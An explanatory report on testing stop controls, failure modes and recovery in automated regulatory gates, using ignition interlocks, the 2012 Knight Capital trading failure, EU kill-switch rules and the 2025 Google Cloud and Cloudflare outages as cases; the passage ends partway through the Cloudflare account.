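# Testing stop controls, degraded operation and recovery in automated regulatory gates

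## What an automated regulatory gate is and what its failure tests must show

An automated regulatory gate permits, blocks or holds an action according to a rule, without a person deciding each case. Such gates check travellers at borders, gun buyers and orders sent to stock exchanges, and in a few places an AI now decides whether a patient gets a prescription. Some gates use rules written in ordinary code and others use a machine-learning model. Most apply the law, though a company may also build one to enforce its own policy. Every gate checks actions before they happen, so a fault either lets forbidden actions through or holds up lawful ones, sometimes thousands before anybody notices.

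Most tests check whether a gate decides correctly. A gate also needs failure tests, which show whether people can stop it, what happens while it is down or degraded, and whether it can return to service safely. There appears to be no single standard for these tests. The available methods come from process-plant safety, software operations, medical statistics and device certification, and some fit automated gates better than others.

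An everyday example is the ignition interlock, a breath tester wired into a convicted drunk driver's car that prevents it from starting until the driver gives an acceptable breath sample. *Model Specifications for Breath Alcohol Ignition Interlock Devices (BAIIDs)* (2013), the voluntary testing guidelines from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), shows how many separate things there are to test. The decision logic compares the breath reading with a set point of 0.02 g/dL. The data include the sample, the sensor's calibration and the date of the last service. The people and organizations involved include the driver, the workshop that maintains the device and the court or agency that supervises the driver. Some states also allow an emergency override, which lets the car start without a passing sample. This override is a stop control, which is any way of halting a gate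 or one of its functions at once, also called a "kill switch" or "red button".

NHTSA left the override to the states and dropped its proposed test of it. An interlock can therefore meet the federal specifications even though no federal test has covered its override. Interlocks also require further samples while the engine is running, and NHTSA had intended drivers to pull over for them. LifeSafer, a manufacturer, replied that drivers give at least 500,000 of these samples a day, 99% of them while the car is moving, although every vendor tells them not to. Colorado added that pulling over can be more dangerous, such as in a long mountain tunnel. The 99% is a vendor's figure, and NHTSA had little crash data to compare with it, but a bench test with a stationary car plainly does not reproduce how people use the device.

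### Failing closed, open or stale

A gate that cannot decide fails closed if it blocks the action and fails open if it allows it. The interlock fails closed if its owner neglects it. In NHTSA's test, the device signals that it needs service after 30 days, repeats the message for seven more days and then prevents the car from starting. If a driver misses a sample at speed, the same device typically honks the horn instead of cutting the engine, because cutting the engine in traffic would endanger everybody nearby.

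The choice between failing open and failing closed depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the rule should block a share s of arriving cases, a wrongly allowed case does harm A, and a wrongly blocked case does harm B. While the gate is down, the average harm per case is s × A if it fails open and (1 − s) × B if it fails closed. Failing closed does less harm when s × A exceeds (1 − s) × B. If one case in 100 should be blocked, this requires a wrongly allowed case to do more than 99 times the harm of a wrongly blocked one.

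This sum is only a starting point. The share s may rise during an outage, since people with something to hide have reason to hurry through a gate they know is open. B usually grows with time, because somebody delayed for a week rather than an hour may lose their job instead of just being inconvenienced. Some wrong permissions are also impossible to undo, whereas a person the gate blocks can often come back later.

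A single system may need both policies. The Princess Marijke locks, on a Dutch waterway, have traffic lights for ships and doors that also hold back floodwater. *A formal specification of the desired software behaviour of the Princess Marijke* (2025) forbids a green light unless sensors measure that the doors are open, so a broken sensor keeps ships out. To close the doors, the software only needs to have set the entry lights to red. The specification deliberately does not require a measurement that they show red, because one broken lamp could then leave the land behind the lock unprotected.

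Some gates can also fail stale, which means that when they cannot read new rules or data, they keep using the last version known to work. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for websites, adopted this as its first choice after two global outages in late 2025. Where no old version is available, its engineers choose between failing open and failing closed for each product, depending on whether reduced service is better than none. Stale rules suit a filter whose settings change only slightly from day to day, but they are dangerous where the newest data matter most, as with a list of revoked permissions. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a prototype gate that controls the actions of AI agents and rejects requests whenever it cannot reach its revocation service or the policy has changed since the agent received its permission. Otherwise, an attacker could cut the gate off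 from the network and use an old, compromised certificate.

Somebody has to check that the installed system behaves as its designers chose. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a policy gate for AI agents with one setting for whether it enforces the policy and another for what happens when the decision service does not respond. By default, the second setting allows the action and raises an alert. If an administrator turns on enforcement without changing that default, the gate fails open.

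### Stopping, holding and recovering

A stop control passes its test if a named person can halt every running copy of the gate within a time fixed in advance, from the place where that person normally works. Speed matters. In 2012 Knight Capital, an American trading firm, took about 45 minutes to halt software that was sending out unintended orders. The tester should also check that each case in progress at the moment of the stop ends as allowed, blocked or held, with a record of which. The gate's own log is weak evidence of how a case ended. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) separates denial before an action from denial afterwards, when the action has already run and the gate only withholds the result. If the action is irreversible, only denial beforehand offers any protection, so a tester has to check whether the payment left the bank or the order reached the exchange.

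Operators must also be able to reach the stop control during the failure that makes it necessary. Cloudflare protected its infrastructure with its own security products, so a network-wide outage could lock its engineers out of the tools they needed to repair the network. The company has since built backup authorization routes for 18 key services, and it rehearsed its emergency procedures with more than 200 staff on April 7, 2026.

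Cases keep arriving while the gate is stopped. A degraded mode is a defined way of working with reduced speed, scope or automation while part of the gate is unavailable. A manual fallback is a degraded mode in which people make the decisions that the gate normally makes. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, call fallback "a designed operating regime, not an improvised human response". Their design assigns each warning signal a predefined action and a named owner. Depending on the signal, the system narrows the range of actions it may take, switches to more conservative rules or defers to people.

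To test this, engineers can cut off each dependency in turn (the rule store, the data feed, the network, the log) and check whether the gate enters the mode that its documentation specifies. The tests should also cover slow responses and malformed data. Operators need to know that the mode has changed. *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures*, Open Security Architecture's reproduction of text from the US government's catalogue of security controls, includes alerting operators and giving them specific instructions for what to do next. A manual fallback passes if staff can maintain the planned rate throughout a realistic outage, with an error rate that the responsible authority accepted beforehand. A one-hour exercise with the best team and a light workload is weak evidence of this.

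Whether anyone can repair the damage later depends on what was recorded. The gate in *No Decision Without a Record* writes a marker to disk before it lets an unchecked action run, so that reviewers can find the gap. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* recommends a separate "unevaluated" label for such cases. Counting them as compliant would make the gate look more reliable than it is, and counting them as violations would make it look less reliable.

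Recovery means returning the gate to normal service, clearing the backlog and correcting wrong decisions made during the outage. If cases arrive at a rate of a per hour and staff handle m per hour by hand, an outage of T hours leaves a backlog of (a − m) × T cases. If the restored gate can process c cases per hour and new cases keep arriving at the same rate, the backlog takes (a − m) × T / (c − a) hours to clear.

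If a gate receives 200 cases an hour and staff can handle 50 an hour manually, a six-hour outage leaves 150 × 6 = 900 cases waiting. A restored capacity of 260 an hour leaves 60 an hour for the backlog, so the queue takes 15 hours to clear, two and a half times as long as the outage. If everybody is served in order of arrival, the person who waits longest arrives 90 minutes after the failure and waits four and a half hours. The clearing time depends most on spare capacity. At 220 an hour the same backlog takes 45 hours to clear, and at 200 it never clears. Keeping the manual staff at work after the restart would cut the 15 hours to about eight.

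If the gate fails open, the 900 cases go ahead unchecked, and somebody still has to review them afterwards, when a reversal may be difficult or useless.

The formula also assumes that cases arrive at a steady rate. This is often untrue just after a restart, when many parts of a system may restart or retry at the same moment and create a load called a restart surge. If all 900 waiting cases come back at once, a gate that handles 260 an hour well may fail again within minutes. A recovery test should restart the gate against a realistic queue. It should also check that the gate has kept enough information about its state to resume without losing or repeating decisions, which is similar to the requirement in Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State*. To pass, the gate must clear the backlog within the promised time without collapsing again, and there must be a list of the decisions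 that need correcting.

### From the laboratory to staged release

Laboratory tests come first, and they catch many problems. The Volpe Center, the US government laboratory that examines the breath testers used by police and transport employers, finds that 90 to 95% of submitted devices initially fail to conform. The laboratory is also the safest place to break a gate on purpose. However, the results apply only to the version tested. The New York State Department of Health, which approves interlocks based on independent laboratory reports, wants additional testing after any change that could affect performance, including software changes. Even thorough laboratory tests cannot include real drivers giving breath samples at speed.

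In shadow mode, the gate runs on real cases but its outputs have no effect. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) tests an AI-agent gate with an "observe" mode of this kind, in which the gate evaluates the policy and records a decision, but the action proceeds regardless. Operators use shadow mode to find out what a policy would block before it disrupts anyone's work. They also learn about volume, missing data and disagreements with existing decisions, but not how people respond to a refusal, because nobody receives one. Nobody appeals, tries again or looks for a way around the gate, and no queue forms. Testing a stop control in shadow mode also can't show how halting the gate affects the people who rely on it, because nobody depends on it yet.

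In a supervised trial, people watch the gate during a limited period of real or realistic operation and can overrule or halt it. Refusals now have consequences, so queues and complaints appear. Because reviewers catch errors that would otherwise reach the public, the observed rate of harm reflects the gate and its reviewers together. Counting every correction as a failure of the gate gives a better estimate of the gate's own error rate, although it still misses the errors that reviewers overlooked. A trial may also have more staff, and more attentive staff, than the gate will have a year later.

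Staged release gives a gate more cases or more authority in steps, each conditional on the results of the last. The European Union's Entry/Exit System, which records travellers' faces and fingerprints, began in steps in October 2025. Cloudflare now sends many of its software changes first to a segment that serves only non-paying customers, and rolls them back automatically if monitoring detects a problem. One of its systems went through this process more than 50 times in seven days. The method works well when failures show up quickly and a rollback restores the earlier state. A wrongful refusal at a border may come to light months after every stage has passed, and restoring the earlier software does not undo the refusal. Faults that depend on full load can also stay hidden until the last step, and the early group may contain easier cases than the later ones.

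### How many clean trials are enough

A gate that has never failed in testing may still fail too often. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, as the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/n approximation to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

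*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, apply the same reasoning to a common practice of trusting an AI agent with a type of action after ten clean approvals. Ten approvals cannot exclude a failure rate of 25.9%. To show a failure rate below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 clean trials.

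*CORE-RL* (2026) calculates how many trials are needed to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence, a looser standard than the usual 95%. The requirement is 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one failure, 132 with three and 306 with ten. These figures assume that the system stays the same throughout. If engineers repair the fault after the first failure, the earlier trials tested a different version, so it is more cautious to restart the count.

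The assumption most likely to be wrong is that trials are independent. Three thousand travellers who pass one camera on one sunny afternoon are not 3,000 independent trials of a border gate. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, point out that software failures often cluster, because difficult inputs arrive together or because a first failure corrupts the program's internal state. They also find that in some scenarios a record with no failures justifies less confidence than a record with a few. This can make sense because a run of successes is also what one would see if each trial merely repeated the one before.

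The count of zero must also come from a thorough search. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before concluding anything from finding none. In gates, the cases most easily missed are usually the wrongly allowed ones, because the people allowed through don't complain.

At 200 cases an hour, shadow mode can collect 3,000 decisions in 15 hours. Evidence about outages and stops accumulates much more slowly. A team that tested its stop control every week would need almost 58 years to reach 3,000 tests.

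### The chance that a stop control fails when needed

Engineers who build emergency shutdown equipment for chemical plants have the same problem, and they approach it through the time that a hidden fault can last. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a stop control does not work when somebody calls on it. For a device that sits idle between periodic tests, HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses the average

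PFD ≈ λ × T / 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures and T is the interval between tests. The division by two has a simple explanation. A hidden fault may arise at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval before a test reveals it. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, accordingly also read the result as the average share of time that the device is out of action.

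*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) describes a valve that has 1.5 dangerous failures per million hours and is tested once a year. The approximation gives a 0.0066 probability of failure on demand, or about one failure in 150 demands. Jahanian's fuller formula, which includes eight hours for repairs, gives almost the same result. A less dependable stop control, with one hidden failure every ten years on average, would fail once in 20 demands if its owner tested it yearly and once in 240 if they tested it monthly.

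The formula holds only when values are small, the failure rate is constant, repairs are quick and demands are rare. For HSE, rare means no more than one demand a year and no more than two per test interval. The formula also assumes a perfect test. Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that such a test takes place under conditions identical to those of a real demand, reveals every hidden failure, causes no new ones, and is followed by repairs that leave the device as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic, but realistic enough in some cases.

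An HSE example shows the limit of testing only part of a device. A valve with a failure rate of 0.016 a year and a full test every four years has a 0.032 probability of failing when needed. Adding a partial test every three months lowers this to 0.015, but even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 0.014, because the faults they miss can go undetected until the next full test. Pressing a stop button every week has the same limit if the test never checks whether orders stop reaching the exchange.

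Backup devices help less than one might expect, because a single cause can disable all of them. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a system that needs any two of three identical devices to work, and assume that one failure in ten has a cause common to all three. These shared causes account for about 87% of the system's probability of failure. Similarly, two stop buttons that depend on the same login server would both fail if that server did.

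The formula only partly fits software. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* notes that the average was designed mainly for hardware, which breaks down over time, whereas a design error in software gives a constant chance of failure at every demand, however recent the last test. Frequent testing is still useful for a software stop control, because processes hang, passwords expire and somebody may add a server that the stop command does not reach. These faults build up between tests, much as faults in a valve do. For a programming error present from the first day, which does not build up this way, the tester must again count trials without a failure.

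## Knight Capital, 2012, and the kill switches that trading rules now require

On August 1, 2012, a programming error that had sat untriggered in Knight Capital's software for seven years led to a loss of more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

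Knight accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, called SMARS, split each incoming "parent" order into "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. SMARS ran on ordinary coded rules and was not itself a gate. A gate between SMARS and the exchanges should have checked each child order before it left, but Knight had no adequate check there.

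### How the failure unfolded

The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a new program for small investors' orders on August 1, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. Knight intended this code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. To switch on the new code, the developers reused a yes-or-no flag that had once switched on Power Peg. If a server still had only the old code, setting the flag to "yes" would start Power Peg instead of the new function.

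Power Peg had once counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code and did not retest Power Peg, so nobody noticed that the function could no longer stop sending child orders once the parent was complete.

Starting on July 27, 2012, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. Installing the code in steps did not reveal the omission, presumably because no order carried the flag until the exchange's program opened.

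At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began sending a group of staff emails that mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them on arrival, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and continuously sent child orders. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

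Senior staff noticed a problem at the opening. A large position was building up in the 33 Account, an internal account that temporarily held, among other things, trades the systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block anything. The monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened. It did not display the limits or raise automatic alarms, and it fell behind when volume was high. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where this one came from.

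Knight's technicians searched for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so further orders activated it there too. An emergency measure can trigger another fault, as Cloudflare's kill switch also did in 2025.

The SEC says the incident lasted approximately 45 minutes. In that time, 212 parent orders produced millions of child orders and about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares.

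Stopping the router did not undo those trades. Knight held about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks that it had not meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of 74 other stocks that it did not own and would have to buy back. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Other investors had traded at distorted prices, which helped some and hurt others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Many of the orders broke short-selling rules because Knight had neither marked them as short sales nor arranged to borrow the shares.

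### Tests that would have exposed the faults

According to the SEC, either a simple double-check of the installation or a procedure that fed the emails into Knight's monitoring could have prevented the events. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter. The table adds tests for the faults that appeared once orders were being sent.

| Fault | Test that would have exposed it |
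|---|---|
| One server lacked the new code | Send a flagged test order through each of the eight servers separately |
| Power Peg could no longer stop | Complete a parent order in a test environment and check that the child orders cease |
| Nobody acted on the 97 emails | Trigger the error on purpose and time how long a named person takes to respond |
| Exceeding a limit blocked nothing | Push a simulated position past $2 million and check that orders stop leaving the firm |
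| The router stayed connected during the search for the cause | Run a timed drill in which staff must disconnect it without knowing what is wrong |
| Removing the new code spread the fault | Rehearse the rollback while flagged orders keep arriving |

Testing the position limit would probably have saved the most money. Knight built up about $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, an average of almost $2.5 million a second. Even if the pace was ten times slower at first, when only one server was faulty, the positions would have passed $2 million in under ten seconds. A limit that blocked orders would have taken effect long before anybody could diagnose the fault. Each minute Knight's staff spent diagnosing it cost the firm an average of about $10 million.

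Knight also needed a fallback test, in which staff run the business with SMARS off and see where customers' orders go. The router carried about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting it would have had real consequences. People who have never worked without a system have reason to hesitate before switching it off. The SEC found that Knight's technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, though it did not find that anyone hesitated because they had never worked without SMARS.

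Ten months earlier, in October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. On Monday morning one desk was still using those data to generate its price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Recovery tests should therefore end with a check that every system has returned to live data. Knight responded by limiting the desk's quoting system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to its recovery checklist. These were sensible repairs to that system, but Knight did not consider whether other systems could send wrong orders for other reasons.

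### The Market Access Rule, and why it did not help

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of accident in November 2010. The first requirements of Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, took effect in July 2011, more than a year before the failure. According to the SEC's notice of the final rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), it applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar venue, including those that let customers trade through their connection.

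The broker's automated checks must block any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit, which applies to total exposure rather than to each order alone. The checks must also block orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or because they duplicate earlier ones. The rule covers both single orders and orders over a short period, which matters because a child order from a runaway router can look ordinary by itself. Further controls must ensure that orders comply with other regulations.

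Brokers generally have to control the checks themselves, even when a customer is trading. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* describes a narrow exception in SEC staff guidance. A broker may assign specific regulatory checks to a client by contract, but only if the client is also a broker-dealer, is better placed to carry them out and is not trading for its own account.

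The rule also requires a written description of the controls, a review at least once a year and an annual certification by the chief executive. In *Market Access Rule*, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, treats periodic tests of the controls as the basis for that certification.

Knight assessed its controls before the rule took effect, and the participants concluded that the firm complied. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended. Nobody considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, so the lack of a check on orders leaving it did not come up. Knight's other systems had controls against erroneous orders, but these acted before the orders reached SMARS. SMARS itself limited how far an order's price could stray from the market price, but this limit did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction,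 as all 212 parent orders did.

Later reviews were no better. Some employees thought the written procedures required them to evaluate the controls, while others thought they only had to confirm that controls existed. The written description omitted one trading desk until July 2012, although that desk had made erroneous trades in the months before. In March 2012 the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error. Eight senior employees, who all believed that the firm complied, had signed a supporting report with a similar error.

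To find a missing control, a reviewer has to start from a failure, such as a router that never stops sending orders, and trace it through the firm's systems to see what would halt it, because checking a list of existing controls can only reveal broken ones. The rule's broad wording allowed Knight to skip this. Even when the SEC faulted Knight for lacking guidance on disconnecting, it relied on a general duty to have "reasonably designed" controls, not an explicit requirement for a kill switch. Knight paid $12 million and agreed to hire an independent consultant, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

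### The kill functionality in European law

European Union law is more explicit about stop controls. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, sets the technical standards for algorithmic trading firms under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. It has applied since January 3, 2018. The UK kept these standards after leaving the EU, and they appear in *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017) in the Handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

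RTS 6 requires a firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that staff can cancel only the orders of a faulty algorithm. Compliance staff must have access to the kill functionality or be in contact at all times with someone who does.

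Cancelling open orders would not have been enough at Knight, because millions had already become trades and the router kept sending new ones. RTS 6 therefore requires other controls that act on the source of the orders. One is a throttle that disables the system after a trading strategy has run a preset number of times, until a designated person turns it back on. The throttle comes closest to what Knight lacked, because it works even if nobody is paying attention. RTS 6 also requires alerts within five seconds of the event, whereas Knight's emails went unread for an hour and a half.

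The ordinary pre-trade checks include limits on the price, value and size of each order and on the number of messages sent to an exchange. A firm may submit an order that these checks have blocked only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception, and a designated individual must authorize it.

Halting can itself do damage, since it may leave a firm with positions it has only partly hedged. Suppose a firm has bought $50 million of shares and is selling futures to offset any fall in their price. It has sold half the futures it needs when somebody cancels all its orders. The firm is now exposed on $25 million of shares, and a 2% fall would cost it $500,000. Halting may also harm the market if the firm normally supplies many of the available orders and suddenly stops trading.

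RTS 6 addresses this by requiring firms to prepare for a shutdown. They need a policy on when to use the kill functionality and an alternative way to manage the remaining orders and positions. They must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, and must review and test these arrangements every year. When an alarm sounds, a firm may adjust the algorithm or withdraw from the market in an orderly way instead of stopping everything at once. It must also be able to calculate its exposure in real time, so that the people who take over know what the firm holds.

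This is a reasonable answer, but it leaves the hardest judgment to the firm. A hurried stop may cost more than a short delay if sound algorithms built the positions and the open orders are meant to protect them. But if faulty software is creating the positions, they keep growing during the delay, as Knight's did by almost $150 million a minute. Staff may not know in the first minute which situation they are in. A useful drill would therefore begin with simulated positions already open. One team would stop the algorithm, and another would reduce the positions through a connection that does not depend on the algorithm.

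### Testing duties under RTS 6

Firms must test their algorithms in an environment separate from live trading. The tests have to show that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, keeps working in stressed markets and can be switched off where necessary. This protects the market from experiments, but it would probably have missed the fault at Knight, because the new code worked on the seven servers that had it and was missing from the eighth. RTS 6 also requires a designated person to review every material change to the live systems before it is made. Even with this review, a missed server would be caught only if somebody also checked what the technicians had installed.

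Before deployment, the firm must set limits on the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of venues it uses. These limits work as a staged release and can limit the damage from a fault that no test covered. They must operate outside the software they restrict, because a control inside it can fail when the software changes, as Power Peg's counter did after Knight moved it.

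Every year, the firm must assess itself against the regulation. Its risk management function writes a validation report, any internal audit function audits it, and senior management approves it. The assessment includes stress tests with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. These tests cover the kill functionality as well as the trading systems.

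Testing at twice the recent peak is a clear standard, but a runaway program could exceed that level. The stress tests must also not affect live trading, so they cannot fully show that a stop command reaches every live server. The regulation does not set a maximum probability that the kill functionality fails on demand.

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The FCA read the firms' latest self-assessments and supporting documents, requested data and met with them. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many stopped any order that breached a control from leaving their internal gateway, a check that Knight lacked. The firms also introduced algorithms slowly, some starting with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Many scrutinised an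 established algorithm as closely as a new one when they moved it to a new market.

Testing was less consistent. Some firms ran unsophisticated simulations or did not appear to consider a wide range of market conditions, and firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendors' simulations. Some self-assessments skipped parts of RTS 6, such as outsourcing and the training of compliance staff. Some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand well how the controls worked. Knight's paperwork had similar weaknesses, though the FCA found these alongside working controls. The FCA later confirmed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required attestations from two firms to make sure they made progress.

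The published findings mostly cover governance, testing and pre-trade controls. The FCA did not report how quickly any firm could cancel its orders, or whether any had practised doing so with positions open. The review is therefore good evidence that these firms can block erroneous orders, but much weaker evidence that they can stop a faulty algorithm.

On February 26, 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market supervisors, issued a non-binding briefing on areas where supervisors' practices had diverged, including pre-trade controls, testing and outsourcing (ESMA, 2026). The briefing draws on a joint supervisory exercise that followed a sudden crash in Nordic stock markets in 2022, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*.

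Another law firm, CMS, summarises the details in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. ESMA treats "hard blocks", which automatically stop an order, as mandatory. It strongly recommends adding "soft blocks", which only warn the trader before submission. Firms should test again after any change that may alter an algorithm's behaviour or risk. They should also collect statistics on how often each control is triggered, which would help to reveal a limit so loose that it never blocks anything. A firm that uses an outside provider's algorithm must be able to suspend it without the provider's consent. Otherwise, losses might grow while the firm waited for the provider to respond.

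The briefing also covers AI, which neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions specifically. ESMA wants firms that use AI to address its effect on trading decisions in their annual self-assessments, and it expects algorithms to be explainable. CMS says many AI tools may not meet that expectation. Trading is not currently a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, so the Act's stop requirement for high-risk systems does not apply to it. By July 2026, the Bank of England was considering kill switches for AI trading, as Computer Weekly reported in *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

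The FCA returned to the subject on November 2, 2026, when it listed algorithmic trading controls among the key areas in *Wholesale banks supervision* (2026). Jakubowski (2026) reported in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* that the regulator had identified failures that led to unintended trading positions and undetected gaps in monitoring.

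## Two policy checks that failed in 2025: Google Cloud and Cloudflare

The two gates in this section enforce a company's own policy, not the law. Google Cloud's Service Control accepts or rejects requests from customers' software, and Cloudflare's web application firewall checks whether a request looks like an attack on a website. This section covers them because both operators published detailed accounts of their failures, with timings for the stop controls. Unlike the SEC's findings on Knight Capital, these accounts come from the companies themselves. Both gates were applying ordinary coded rules when they failed, although Cloudflare also runs a machine-learning check that set off an earlier outage.

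### Google Cloud, June 12, 2025

Programs use Google Cloud by sending it requests, for example to read a file or start a server. Google's management systems check that the sender has permission and has not exceeded its quota, the amount of a service that a customer may use. The core program in these checks, Service Control, runs separately in each region and reads its rules from a regional database. Because quotas apply globally, Google copies any rule change to every region almost instantly.

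Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a customer whose online checkout was failing, reproduces Google's full incident report. On May 29, 2025, Google added new quota checks to Service Control and released the code region by region. The staged release did not test the new checks, because the code ran only when a policy used them and no policy did yet. The code could not handle missing data and had no feature flag, a setting that would have let Google turn on the checks gradually, starting with its internal projects. Google believes a flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers.

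At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database, and copies reached every region within seconds. Service Control crashed when it tried to use a value that did not exist, and it crashed again after each restart because it read the same policy. Google's systems rejected requests they could not check, so the gate failed closed. Servers that customers already had running were unaffected.

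Google had shipped the new code with a "red button" that could turn off that part of the policy check. Its engineers were working on the incident within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The red button was ready to roll out about 25 minutes after the incident started, and the rollout finished within 40 minutes. Although the button already existed, preparing it took about 15 minutes and distributing it took about another 15. A timed drill could have revealed both delays in advance.

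After Google turned off the faulty check, some regions recovered later than others. In its preliminary report, Google (2025) put the start of the incident at 10:49 a.m. and the end of the main disruption outside the us-central1 region at 12:48 p.m. Google's public status page depended on the systems that had failed, so the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

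### The restart surge in us-central1

The us-central1 region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. The stop control had worked, but a surge of database reads during the restart kept the region down. Restarting copies of Service Control all read the same table at about the same time and overloaded the systems behind it. Google's report attributes this to the lack of "randomized exponential backoff", a standard way of spacing out repeated attempts.

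Suppose 1,000 copies of a program start together and query a database that can answer 100 of them a second. Most of the first attempts fail. tianpan.co's *The Thundering Herd Behind Your 429s* (2026) points out that longer waits alone do not solve this, because copies that wait the same length of time retry together. This happens if every failed copy waits one second, then two, then four. If each copy instead retries at a random moment in the next 20 seconds, an average of 50 arrive each second, which the database can handle. A copy has no way to measure how many others are waiting, so it doubles the range after each failure until the load is low enough.

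The Amazon Web Services guidance *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* also recommends limiting the number of retries. Otherwise, a backlog of retries can keep a system overloaded even after engineers have repaired the original fault.

Because Service Control had no random waits built in, Google's engineers had to spread the load themselves by limiting how fast new copies could start and sending some traffic to databases that serve several regions. The smaller regions recovered sooner, so a restart test in a small region might have missed the problem. The test needs to restart as many copies at once as the largest region would.

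After a power failure at a British data center on October 20, 2026, Google's engineers controlled the return of traffic from the beginning. Google Cloud (2026) reports that they began readmitting it gradually almost three and a half hours after power returned to the data halls, and that the backlog then cleared smoothly. Much of the wait was for storage devices to recover, and staff kept off services that would have slowed that recovery. But earlier that morning, work diverted from the failed site had overloaded neighboring ones. A recovery test should include the systems that take over the load as well as those that restart.

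### Cloudflare, December 5, 2025

Cloudflare's servers stand between websites and their visitors, and its firewall holds each request's contents in memory to check them for attacks. On December 3, 2025, the developers of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, disclosed a flaw that let an attacker run code on a vulnerable server with a single request and no password. Cloudflare wanted to inspect larger requests for this attack, so it began to raise the firewall's memory limit from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte.

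Cloudflare (2025) reported on the day of the outage that its engineers were making the change gradually when they noticed that an internal tool for testing new firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so the engineers turned it off with a kill switch designed to disable misbehaving rules quickly. This change reached every server within seconds. Cloudflare had used the kill switch successfully several times before, and the engineers followed the written procedure, but nobody had ever used it on a rule with the action "execute".

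Each firewall rule has a filter, which selects requests, and an action. The "block" action refuses a request, and "log" records it. "Execute" starts a second list of rules, and the testing tool used it to run rules that were not yet public.

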